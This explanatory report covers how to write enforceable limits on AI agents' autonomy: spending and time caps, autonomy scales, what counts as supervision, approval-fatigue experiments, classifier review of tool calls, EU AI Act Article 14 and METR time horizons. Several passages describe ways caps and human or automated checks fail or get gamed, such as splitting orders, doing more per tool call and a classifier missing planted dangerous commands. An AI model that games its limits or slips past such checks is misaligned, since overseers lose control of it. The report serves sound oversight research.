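# How to define enforceable limits on an AI agent's autonomy

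## What a limit on an agent's autonomy has to specify

An AI agent is an AI model equipped with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or making payments. It can issue a refund or delete a file itself, whereas a chatbot returns text to a person, who decides what to do with it. An autonomy cap is a rule that sets a maximum for some measure of what an agent may do on its own and specifies what happens when the agent reaches that maximum. Writing a cap that an inspector could enforce is hard, mostly because autonomy can't be measured directly. The rule has to limit something countable instead, such as minutes or dollars.

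### One refund, step by step

Suppose a customer tells a shop that her kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The shop's agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software that runs the model in a loop, executes its tool calls and applies permissions. The harness sends the model the customer's message, the shop's instructions and a list of tools for looking up an order, reading the returns policy, issuing a refund and sending an email. The model produces only text, and its first output is a request to look up the order. Each request to use a tool is a tool call, the smallest action that logs usually record.

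The harness runs the lookup and returns the result, which shows one $62 kettle delivered nine days ago. A second tool call fetches the shop's policy, which allows refunds for damaged goods within thirty days. A third requests a $62 refund. The harness checks its permission settings, confirms that the amount is below the $100 limit for refunds the agent can make on its own, and sends the refund to the payment processor. The money then leaves the shop's account. A fourth tool call emails the customer, and the loop ends.

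*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the Australian government, describes this cycle as planning, acting and observing, and counts no system as an agent without it. Of the four tool calls in the example, only the refund moved money. The model requested the refund, and the harness sent it to the payment processor. Because the model can only make requests, an enforceable limit has to be set in the harness or further downstream, in the payment account.

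PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) reported that Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, had put an agent of this kind on the market. The agent checks the order, consults the company's rules, triggers the refund and sends the return label, according to Clubic's *Avec l'IA d'Amazon, le service client devinera votre problème avant votre appel*. A person steps in when a case needs a decision, such as whether to approve a refund above the company's ceiling.

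### Capability, authority and autonomy

An agent's capability is what it could do if nothing restricted it. Its authority in a particular deployment is what its deployer permits and the surrounding systems technically allow it to do. Its autonomy is how far it decides and acts without a person directing or approving it. These three can vary separately, although people often use the words as if they rose and fell together.

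An agent can be highly capable and have almost no autonomy. The shop could run the most advanced model available and still have the harness hold every tool call until a clerk clicks "approve". The agent would be like a competent new employee who has to ask before doing anything. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder case at the oil company ExxonMobil, where an agent finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. The company rates the agent at the fourth of five capability levels, which means it can carry out an open-ended workflow from a goal. But the company runs it one level lower, with a supervisor who approves consequential actions, because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt the systems that use the data.

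An agent can also have broad authority but little capability. A shop might give a small, error-prone model the administrator's login to its payment account because setting up a restricted login takes longer. That agent can do few things well, but it could refund every order the shop has ever taken. Zheng and colleagues sensibly treat capability as an upper bound on the autonomy that an organisation should grant, but a payment system does not enforce that bound.

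Safin and Balta (2026) point out in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* that authority and autonomy also vary independently, though they use "agency" for roughly what authority means here. In one of their examples, an agent scans new legislation day and night and posts briefings to an internal dashboard. It works almost unattended but cannot alter any official record. Another agent updates database records and sends formal notices, but only when a human operator triggers each step.

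*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines autonomy more strictly, reserving the word for an agent over which no principal retains authority. A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. By this definition, a driverless car is not autonomous as long as its owner sets the destination and can override the trip. The definition may be useful for other purposes, but a cap needs a property that comes in degrees, and this definition would classify nearly every commercial agent as not autonomous.

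Authority causes the most trouble in practice, because what the deployer tells an agent to do often differs from what its credentials allow. A shop might write "never refund more than $100" into the model's instructions while the refund tool accepts any sum. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) holds that such instructions may steer behaviour but do not by themselves create an enforceable boundary. Similarly, Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* explains that American rules for electronic transfers from consumer accounts presume that a consumer who hands over credentials so that an agent can pay has authorised the transfer, even if the agent went beyond what the consumer intended. Whether the consumer or the company that provides the agent bears the loss remains unsettled. To establish an agent's authority, an inspector should read its permission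 settings before its prompt.

### The five parts of a cap

A cap restricts an agent's authority or autonomy without reducing its capability. An enforceable cap needs five parts. *Approval threshold* (Rijo, 2026), an explainer for the advertising trade, illustrates most of them with an agent that buys advertising under a $20,000 limit and must wait for a person's approval before making a $25,000 purchase.

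In a cap of $20,000 per purchase, the unit is dollars per purchase and the number is 20,000. The unit can also be a category of action, such as deleting backups, in which case the number is often zero. The limit must also specify which agents it applies to: one agent, every agent the company runs, or also the agents that those agents start.

The fourth part, the counting rule, specifies whose actions the inspector adds together and over what period. Rule-writers forget this part most easily. If the advertising limit applies to each purchase separately, the agent can buy the same $25,000 of advertising in two orders of $12,500 without triggering a review. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes that every grant of authority to an agent name the resource, the allowed operation, bounds on values, an expiry date, whether the agent may pass the grant on, and any approval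 it requires. This list overlaps a good deal with the parts of a cap but has no counting rule, perhaps because each grant covers one task. A regulator overseeing a company with thousands of agents would need one.

The last part is what happens at the limit. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) offers a scheme in which an agent acts freely inside the boundary of its delegation, must ask at the boundary, and must escalate or abstain beyond it. For a cap there are four main options:

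- Stop: the harness refuses the tool call. Reid and colleagues call an automatic halt of this sort a circuit breaker.
- Ask: the harness holds the tool call until a person approves it. This weakens with use, since people who face a stream of approval requests start to wave them through, a failure that Reid and colleagues call consent fatigue.
- Report: the action goes ahead and somebody receives a notice.
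- Penalty: the company pays afterwards for having exceeded the limit.

Reports and penalties come too late to prevent the harm they respond to. But a penalty still has some effect when a company has left the harness unrestricted, while "stop" and "ask" have none.

### Rewriting a vague rule

Consider the rule "agents shall operate under appropriate human control". It sounds reasonable and has none of the five parts, except that "agents" gestures at who it applies to. Send two inspectors to the shop. The first finds a manager with a dashboard and a button that shuts the agent down, and passes the shop. The second finds that the agent issued 400 refunds last week and that no person looked at any of them, and fails it. Neither has made a mistake. Zheng and colleagues make agreement between reviewers a design requirement for their own scale, on the ground that approvals and accountability depend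 on the result, and the same requirement serves well for caps. A version that meets it might read:

> A retailer's customer-service agents may together pay out no more than $2,000 in any 24 hours. Payments include refunds, store credit and vouchers. The total covers every agent that acts for the retailer, including agents that other agents start. The payment system must hold any payment that would take the total above $2,000 until an employee, logged in under their own name, approves it. The retailer keeps the payment log for two years and owes a fine for every payment above the limit that lacks such an approval.

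Both inspectors can now check the limit by adding up the refunds in the payment log. If the agents have issued ten refunds of $190 since yesterday afternoon, the total is $1,900, and the eleventh needs a name recorded beside it. The same applies whether one agent issued all eleven or a night agent issued five and a day agent six.

The rewritten rule also no longer depends on the model's judgement. *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (2026), a study of AI in financial decisions, warns about policies that a model must both obey and interpret.

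*Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* reports that regulatory language and tidy formatting correlate with real compliance in normal conditions but diverge from it under stress. A payment system can enforce a spending limit by adding up dollars, without having to interpret anything.

Making the rule precise also narrowed it, from everything the agent does to only money going out. An agent that emails a customer's home address to a stranger complies with it fully. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, want a written delegation policy to cover an agent's purpose, information, coordination and assurance as well as its authority, which is far more than a single cap covers.

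### Five units and four tests

Dollars suited the shop. Five units are plausible candidates for a general rule:

- Running time without a person is the number of minutes or hours an agent works between one human check and the next.
- Class of action sorts tool calls into kinds, such as payments, deletions or publication, and forbids some kinds or requires approval for them.
- Reversibility asks whether anyone can undo an action and at what cost, which Safin and Balta treat as a property of the action itself, whoever approved it.
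- Money is the sum an agent can spend, move or commit its principal to pay.
- Breadth of system access is the range of accounts, databases and machines that an agent's credentials open.

One test of a limit's unit is whether an outsider can measure it without relying on the company's word. An outsider can check refunds against bank records, but there is no such record of how attentive a manager was.

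Another question is whether someone can game the limit. Gaming a cap means complying with its wording without reducing the risk it exists to reduce, as when an order is split into two of $12,500. The company that runs the agent may do this deliberately. An agent may also do it without anyone intending it, if splitting an order is the easiest way to finish the task.

The unit a limit is measured in should also track harm, so that a higher reading goes with more expected damage. Dollars and seconds don't always do this, since an email that reveals someone's home address can cause harm even though it costs nothing and takes a second to send.

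Finally, a cap blocks useful work along with dangerous work, and how much useful work it blocks depends on the unit. A ban on all tool calls would pass the other tests, because it is easy to check, hard to game and very safe, but it would leave the shop without a usable agent. Safin and Balta likewise say that in regulated settings, an agent constrained too tightly offers negligible practical benefit.

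### Why every unit is a proxy

Rule-writers want to limit harm, but nobody can count harm before it happens, so each of the five units is a measurable proxy for it. Proxies are subject to Goodhart's law, which is usually summarized as "a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure." *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) traces this observation to the economist Charles Goodhart, who in 1975 was responding to the experience of central banks. Several had adopted monetary measures as targets, and in most cases the relationship between the chosen measure and inflation then broke down.

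A time limit can reduce the measured length of an agent's unattended runs without reducing the risk. Before any limit exists, long unattended runs probably carry more risk than short ones, because they contain more actions that nobody has looked at. If an organization then sets a maximum of thirty minutes, the easiest way to comply is to have an employee click "continue" every twenty-nine minutes without reading anything.

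*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes two degrees of this failure. Under the weak form of the law, pushing the measure further does nothing for the true goal, and under the strong form it harms the goal. The paper proves that the outcome depends on the discrepancy between measure and goal, particularly on how often it takes extreme values. If extreme discrepancies are very rare, a very good score still tends to mean a good result. If they are fairly common (a "long-tailed" distribution), the best scores come increasingly from cases where the measure and the goal diverge. The employee who clicks "continue" is an example of the weak form. An example of the strong form would be a company that drops the agent's own error checks so that each job fits into thirty minutes, which makes the agent compliant but more dangerous than before.

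The theorem applies only loosely to a cap, because it describes a measure that someone optimises without end, and a cap is a threshold. A company whose agents never run longer than ten minutes has no reason to game a thirty-minute limit. The companies with a reason to game it are those it would hinder, and they may well be the ones it was written for. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) suggests that a suitable combination of several proxies for the same goal might be more robust than a single proxy, but offers this as a direction for further work.

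### Two purposes

How good a proxy is depends on what it stands in for, and autonomy caps can serve two different purposes. They can limit the damage that deployed agents do, such as wrong payments, deleted data and leaked records. They can also slow down AI research that AI agents carry out, where the worry is the speed of progress more than any single action.

The best unit for a limit may differ between agents. Suppose an AI company has an agent that designs and runs experiments on the company's own computers. The agent makes no payments and reaches no outside systems, and the company can delete any of its experiments. A cap on payments or irreversible actions would hardly affect it, even if a thousand copies greatly sped up the company's research. A cap on the total running hours of all copies might affect it. The same cap would be a poor choice for a shop, since an agent with a login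 it shouldn't have can empty the refund account in under a minute.

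## Autonomy levels and what counts as supervision

Autonomy scales describe AI agents well enough, but they make poor thresholds, mostly because a person may watch some of an agent's actions closely and ignore the rest. A limit based on such a scale would forbid agents above a certain grade, which is more direct than counting minutes or dollars. Several research groups have drawn up scales for agents, similar to the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for self-driving cars, which runs from 0, where the driver does everything, to 5, where the car never needs a driver.

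### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its design lets it operate without the user's involvement. Their five levels therefore describe what the user does. To show how the levels differ, they give one agent, with the same model and tools, the same request at every level: a research report on the use of generative AI in the United States.

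| Level | User's role | What happens in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms or summarises a page on request. |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent edit a plan together and divide the tasks. The user can take over the agent's share at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work and asks the user for direction. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no way to take over. |
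| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, lacks a password or needs a signature for a consequential action. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything. The user can read its activity log and press an emergency off-switch. |

The developer chooses the level, and Feng and colleagues want outside bodies to record that choice in "autonomy certificates". A developer would submit a working copy of the agent with an "autonomy case", an evidence-backed argument that the agent behaves at, for example, level 3 and no higher. The certifying body might be a company, a non-profit such as the AI-testing organization METR, or a government agency such as the UK's AI Security Institute. It would run private tests and, if the results supported the developer's case, issue a certificate that other developers and agents could read. A new tool or operating environment would void the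 certificate until the developer renewed it.

Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level by first having it attempt a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. Otherwise the tester repeats the tasks while giving approvals, then advice, then more hands-on help, until the agent reaches that rate. The help it needed determines its level.

This procedure measures how much help an agent needs, but the risk depends on how much help it gets. An error-prone agent would test at a low level because it succeeds only with help, even if a company leaves it running unsupervised all night. Neighbouring levels can also carry much the same risk. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of an agent that earns money on its own. If a level 4 agent can do this after one simple approval, it is hardly safer than a level 5 agent that needs no approval.

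### Scales for permission and impact

Zheng and colleagues define five levels of what an organisation permits an agent to do, from "hands on", where a person calls the agent for one small task at a time, to "mind off", where people write policies and the agent makes every decision within them. A reviewer starts from the highest level the agent's capability allows and steps down until the risk is acceptable. If the lowest level is still too risky, the organisation has to redesign the application. ExxonMobil, for example, restricts a system that helps engineers run oil wells to giving advice, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well.

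*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) builds an agent's profile from scores of 0 to 5 on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy is how far an agent can change its surroundings, weighted by how much those surroundings matter to people. Goal complexity is how well it can break a goal into parts and balance them against each other. Generality is the range of tasks it can handle.

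AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model with tools such as browser control, both score 3 for autonomy. But AlphaGo scores 1 for efficacy, because it can affect only a game of Go, while Claude scores 3. A rule that permitted autonomy up to level 3 would treat the two alike.

This is a good argument against regulating by autonomy level alone, but the efficacy scale has a gap too. It classifies agents by whether they work in a simulation, through human intermediaries or on physical objects. An agent that issues refunds automatically fits none of these categories, because it moves real money without a human intermediary or a physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the scale initial guidance and suggest that speed, scale and reversibility could be added.

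### One agent at several levels

Suppose the shop's agent holds every payment until a clerk approves it but emails customers without asking anyone. On a typical day it requests 20 payments and sends 400 emails.

On Feng and colleagues' scale, a rater who looks at the payments would put the agent at level 4, because the clerk signs off on consequential actions. A rater who looks at the emails would put it at level 5, because nobody approves or redirects them. Raters would split the same way on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale. The payments fit level 3, where an agent relies on its principal for critical decisions, and the emails fit level 4, where an agent acts alone in certain circumstances.

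The agent does not fit any level on Zheng and colleagues' scale. Level 3 requires every action to have a person's approval, be reversible, or come with some way to limit the damage, and a sent email may meet none of these conditions. Level 4 does not fit either, because people at that level do not approve any individual actions, and here the clerk approves every payment.

These raters agree on every fact about the agent but disagree about which of its actions should set its autonomy level. If a regulator used the least supervised action, nearly every useful agent would get the highest level, because nearly all of them read files or run searches without asking. The regulator could instead use the most consequential action, but that requires a list of consequential actions, and the rule could then refer to that list directly and leave out the level.

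Published ratings are also broad. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 products, and the project's website, the AI Agent Index, puts chat agents at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at 4 to 5. Enterprise agents, which automate work inside companies, rate 1 to 2 while someone is designing them and 3 to 5 once they are in use. According to Robotics & Automation News (2026), the rating rises because people configure these agents by hand, but outside events then set off whole workflows automatically. A level 2 rating that is correct while an employee builds the agent could therefore be wrong by that night.

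### What "unsupervised" means

The levels mostly summarise how people supervise an agent, so a rule-writer may do better to define supervision itself. Several of the five units need that definition anyway. For example, an inspector cannot apply a limit of thirty unsupervised minutes without knowing what counts as supervision.

A person can supervise an agent at three different times, and the timing determines what the person can prevent:

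- Prior approval: the harness holds a tool call until a person accepts or rejects it. This can prevent any single action.
- Live monitoring: the agent acts while a person watches and can interrupt it. This can halt the deletion of 10,000 files partway through, but it cannot call back an email.
- Later audit: a person reads the log the next day or the next month. This can only prevent a repetition.

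For the purposes of a cap, an agent is supervised only when an identifiable person either approves or rejects its tool calls before they take effect, or watches them and can stop the agent before the harm is complete. A later audit does not count as supervision. Neither does a sleeping manager whose phone would ring if something went wrong, or an employee who has a live dashboard but cannot stop the agent.

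The definition applies to each action separately, so it can classify the agent that the scales could not. The shop's agent makes its payments under supervision and sends its emails unsupervised, even if a clerk watches every email go out. An agent's level also doesn't determine whether it is supervised. A level 5 agent counts as supervised during a long file deletion if someone is following the log and is ready to switch it off, while a level 4 agent is usually unsupervised between approvals.

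The definition depends on the words "deciding" and "watching", which are hard to verify. A log can show that a person clicked "approve" but not that they read the request.

### How people supervise agents in practice

Some of the best data on this come from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The paper used two sources. The first was a sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, through which other companies' software uses Claude. The sample covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic could not link the calls into sessions and so could not follow an agent from start to finish. The second was Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. Anthropic could follow whole sessions there, but nearly all the work is programming. Claude classified the data because privacy constraints kept Anthropic's researchers from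 inspecting it by hand.

Claude Code at that time asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approve, which allows every action without asking, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working to when it stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary.

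These figures also make it harder to certify a product. Two customers who buy the same coding agent can supervise it quite differently a year later, so a certificate would have to specify the approval settings as well as the agent's design.

Anthropic's conclusion is plausible, but the data allow other explanations. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and that the default settings pushed beginners towards approval. An interruption also shows only that somebody was watching at that moment. The other 91% of turns include those where the user was watching and saw no reason to interrupt, and those where nobody was watching. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. Stopping a dangerous action is not among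 the five common reasons that Anthropic lists.

Claude also stopped on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. About 11% of its stops were requests for approval or confirmation before acting. These stops are useful, but a cap can't depend on them because the model decides when to ask.

On the public API, Claude classified 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks as having some human involvement, compared with 67% for highly complex ones. When Anthropic checked a selection by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats the figures as upper bounds, although it notes that customers may review an agent's work later, which Claude would not see. The gap of 20 percentage points is even less certain, because Claude may have made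 this mistake more often on simple tasks than on complex ones, or the reverse. If the gap is real, human involvement is least common on the tasks with the most steps, where approving each step is least practical.

### Approval at volume

Suppose a rule requires a person to approve every tool call, and one clerk receives 300 requests in an hour. Working without breaks, the clerk has an average of 12 seconds for each request. That may be enough time to compare a $62 refund with an order, but not to read a command that deletes files, work out which files it affects and find out whether anybody needs them. If a proper check takes two minutes, one person can handle 30 requests an hour, so the company needs ten people.

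Users approve almost all permission prompts. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic figure that users approved 93% of Claude Code's prompts. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the rate at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. They probably read a plan more carefully than the hundredth command that follows from it, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with. And 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission prompts or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

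The same article describes an experiment that tested reviewers' attention directly. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers a coding job without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts, a count the clerk with 300 requests an hour would reach in ten minutes.

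The testers were not working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than programmers whose own files are at stake. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was introducing an alternative to manual approval. Still, the low refusal rate fits automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what an automated system proposes.

A cap that depends on approvals should therefore also limit how many requests each reviewer receives per hour. An inspector could also use the vendor's method of planting a few dangerous requests and counting how many the reviewers refuse. That count would help measure whether reviewers are actually deciding, which a record of clicks does not.

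### Review by another AI

Anthropic's "auto mode" uses an automated classifier instead of manual approval to check each tool call. The classifier blocks calls that look irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment, and Claude then looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other apps on those plans.

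The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped 6 that the classifier had let through, so adding them as a second check after it would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943. The remaining 110 commands got past both.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In a blog post about the announcement, the software developer Willison (2026) agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not produce safe behaviour. He also points to the 11% of dangerous commands that the classifier missed and asks for more independent confirmation.

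Whether such a check counts as supervision depends on who can be the supervisor. Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI agent. A level 4 agent's approver could then be an agent running at level 5, with no person in the chain.

Review by AI should not count as supervision under a cap on unsupervised time, because a company could then satisfy any such cap by adding a second model. An inspector also needs a person who can answer for a decision, which is why the rewritten refund rule requires a name beside each payment above its limit. The reviewing model may also make the same mistakes as the agent if both come from the same developer.

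The evidence for automated checks is still good enough that rules should encourage them. A company could have software screen every tool call and send only the doubtful ones to a person, who might then see ten requests a day instead of 300 an hour. The rule could require this screening but count only the person's decisions as supervision.

### The dispute over mandatory approval

In its February study, Anthropic argued that it is too early for regulators to prescribe particular forms of oversight. It said that a duty to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that the focus should be on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this position because it sells agents, which such a duty would slow down. Its experiment does support its claim about approving every action, because people who approve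 nearly everything prevent very little. But it lacks similar evidence for monitoring, since neither of its studies measured what share of harmful actions a person catches that way.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, start from the risks of giving up control. They examine how the benefits and risks for fourteen values, from accuracy to truthfulness, change as an agent becomes more autonomous. Some benefits grow, such as how much an agent can help, but so do the risks to safety, privacy and security. Developers can block dangerous routes, such as messages to third parties, as long as they control the code an agent can use, but an agent that writes and runs its own code can open routes nobody foresaw. They also cite a Cold War false alarm in which computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles, and people discovered the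 error by comparing warning systems.

Supporters of full autonomy argue that artificial general intelligence (roughly, a system as able as people across most tasks) would be fully autonomous and could help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues respond that people should keep some control over such a system too.

The paper's definition of a fully autonomous agent is hard to use in a rule. In the text, such an agent can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints, but in the table of levels, creating and running new code is enough. Under the table's version, an ordinary coding agent is fully autonomous even if its user approves every command, while a refund agent with a fixed list of tools is not, even if nobody looks at it for a year. A ban based on this definition would restrict what agents can do without specifying how much supervision they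 need.

The two sides are closer on approval than they first appear, since Mitchell and colleagues ask for reliable ways to override an agent without requiring approval for every step. They differ more over trust. Anthropic believes existing models could handle more autonomy than people give them, and it attributes users' growing trust largely to experience. Mitchell and colleagues count misplaced trust among the risks, because people are more likely to believe a system's errors when it is usually right. In support of this concern, the testers refused fewer dangerous commands after fifty prompts.

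The EU's AI Act also puts more weight on the power to intervene than on approval of each action. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, which include many used for hiring and credit scoring. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. Article 14 requires specific approvals only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

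These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The shop's refund agent would probably fall outside the high-risk category. For agents inside it, Article 14 sets no maximum number of requests per reviewer and no maximum time between checks, so a company that gives its reviewer a stop button and 12 seconds per request could at least argue that it complies.

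## Limits on running time without a person

Article 14 sets no maximum time between checks, although such a maximum is probably the easiest autonomy cap to write. A rule like "No agent may run for more than 60 minutes without a person" needs only a clock. It works fairly well for scheduling reviews but badly for limiting how much work an agent does, because the amount done in an hour varies enormously and people measure an agent's hours in at least four ways.

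### Four ways to time one job

Suppose the shop asks its agent at 6 p.m. to match 3,000 refunds against the bank's records. The agent waits until 10 p.m. for the bank to publish the day's file, then finishes the job in 30 minutes with 90 tool calls. A bookkeeper would have needed two working days. A rule could measure this job by elapsed time, computing time, number of steps, or the time a skilled person would need. A one-hour limit allows the job if it counts computing time, but forbids it if it counts elapsed time or a skilled person's time.

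| What the cap counts | Example of a cap | Log that would show compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Clock time since the last human input | An agent must pause 60 minutes after a person last gave it input. | The harness's timestamps for every tool call and every human input |
| Computing time | A company's agents may use 100 chip-hours between reviews. | The cloud provider's usage records |
| Steps | An agent must pause after 200 tool calls. | The harness's log of tool calls |
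| Time a skilled person would need | An agent may not take on a job that would take a skilled person more than eight hours. | No automatic log; somebody has to estimate the time for each job |

Software that produces the first kind of log already exists. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* measures turns in Claude Code from records in OpenTelemetry, a common standard for logging what software does. It defines a turn as a run of interactions between one human input and the next. The company that runs the agent would have to supply this log, since a model's developer may be unable to link separate requests into sessions.

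One advantage of limiting computing time is that an outside company, the cloud provider, records it. The limit also covers parallel copies, because ten copies use about ten times as much computing time as one. But a newer chip does more work in an hour than an old one. A rule could instead count tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) cites a test of very long coding jobs in which each attempt used 27.2 million tokens on average. A token budget does not allow more work when the same model runs faster, though a better model may need fewer tokens for the same job.

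Limits on the number of steps have a similar weakness. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents often take fewer actions than people do, partly because they can write a program in one go. A single tool call can also start a script that deletes 10,000 files, so a company could comply with a limit of 200 calls by having the agent do more in each one.

### How METR measures the length of a task

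The fourth quantity, human working time, is best known from METR's "time horizon". METR calculates it as follows:

1. It collects over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that software can check. One of them, as Understanding AI describes it, asks for custom graphics-chip code for a trade-execution tool and takes programmers about eight hours.
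2. It pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as possible. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours.
3. It has the model attempt each task six times inside a harness and records the successes.
4. It fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains.
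5. It reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 80%.

The curve can be written as p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k), where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which p is one half), and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. An early version of METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons. At that ratio, a model with a 50% horizon of five hours would have an 80% horizon of about one hour, and the curve would give it a 36% chance on a ten-hour task and a 20% chance on a 25-hour task.

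Results on individual tasks do not follow the curve closely. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR found that among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### The latest values

The same early paper put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at around 50 minutes. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. METR's newest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports, citing The Information, that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

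Estimates of how fast the horizon is growing vary with the period and the tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. For the period since 2024, METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of 89 days on a new set of tasks and 109 days on the old set. Faisal puts the November figure at about 3.6 months, a rate at which the horizon grows roughly tenfold in a year.

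The highest values are also the least certain. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The newest models failed few of those tasks, which makes it hard to estimate the task length at which their success rate falls to 50%. *How to game the METR plot* makes the related complaint that the range of task lengths that decided a model's score contained only 14 tasks, so one or two extra successes could raise the horizon considerably.

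METR's November update includes much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That should help with the shortage of long tasks, although the lengths of the new ones are estimates. METR also tested the models on work that requires judgement, and they did much worse. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful.

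### Why the horizon can't serve as a time limit

The time horizon measures capability on test tasks, not how long an agent ran or how long anybody left it alone. A model with a five-hour horizon might need only one hour for a task that takes a person five, since METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A clerk might also use that model only for ten-second questions and approve every reply.

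Results on test tasks may also be a poor guide to performance in a particular workplace. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of agents to estimate that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. By his calculation, the benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. The OpenAI figure is rough because it includes his own upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, but a gap that large would probably remain after substantial correction.

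Part of the gap may come from whose time is measured. METR's contractors start without knowing the project, as a new employee would, and Naam cites estimates that a specialist could be up to ten times faster. This is a serious problem for a cap measured in human time. If a job takes a newcomer ten hours and a specialist one, whether it exceeds an eight-hour limit depends on whose time is used. METR deals with this by timing people on a fixed set of tasks, but a shop can't hire three bookkeepers to time every job before giving it to an agent.

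A company could also stay under a cap by dividing the work. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, which makes sense for measuring difficulty. If a cap used the same convention, a company could give an agent a thousand hours of work in one-hour pieces.

### How long agents run in practice

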